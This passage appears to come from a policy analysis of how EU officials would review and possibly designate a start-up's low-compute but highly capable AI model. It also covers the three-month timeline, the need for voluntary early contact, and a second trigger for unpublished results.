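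3. **Hold a review, within two weeks of the results.** If the gain is real but the model is still weak, the Commission has little basis for designating it. Officials could ask the start-up to notify them before it trains a larger version, and adjust their estimates of how much compute a dangerous model would need. If the model already has high-impact capabilities, the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert and the Commission can designate it despite its low compute. Officials would also warn the people who defend important computer networks.

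The whole process takes about three months, but the start-up could train a much larger model in less than two weeks. Officials would therefore have to contact the company as soon as the paper appeared, while the checks were still under way, and its cooperation at that point would be voluntary.

The process would also fail if the start-up never published its results. To cover that case, officials could add a second trigger for when a company's model performs much better than expected from the company's known computing power. This trigger would work only once the model was available for testing, so officials would have less time to respond.
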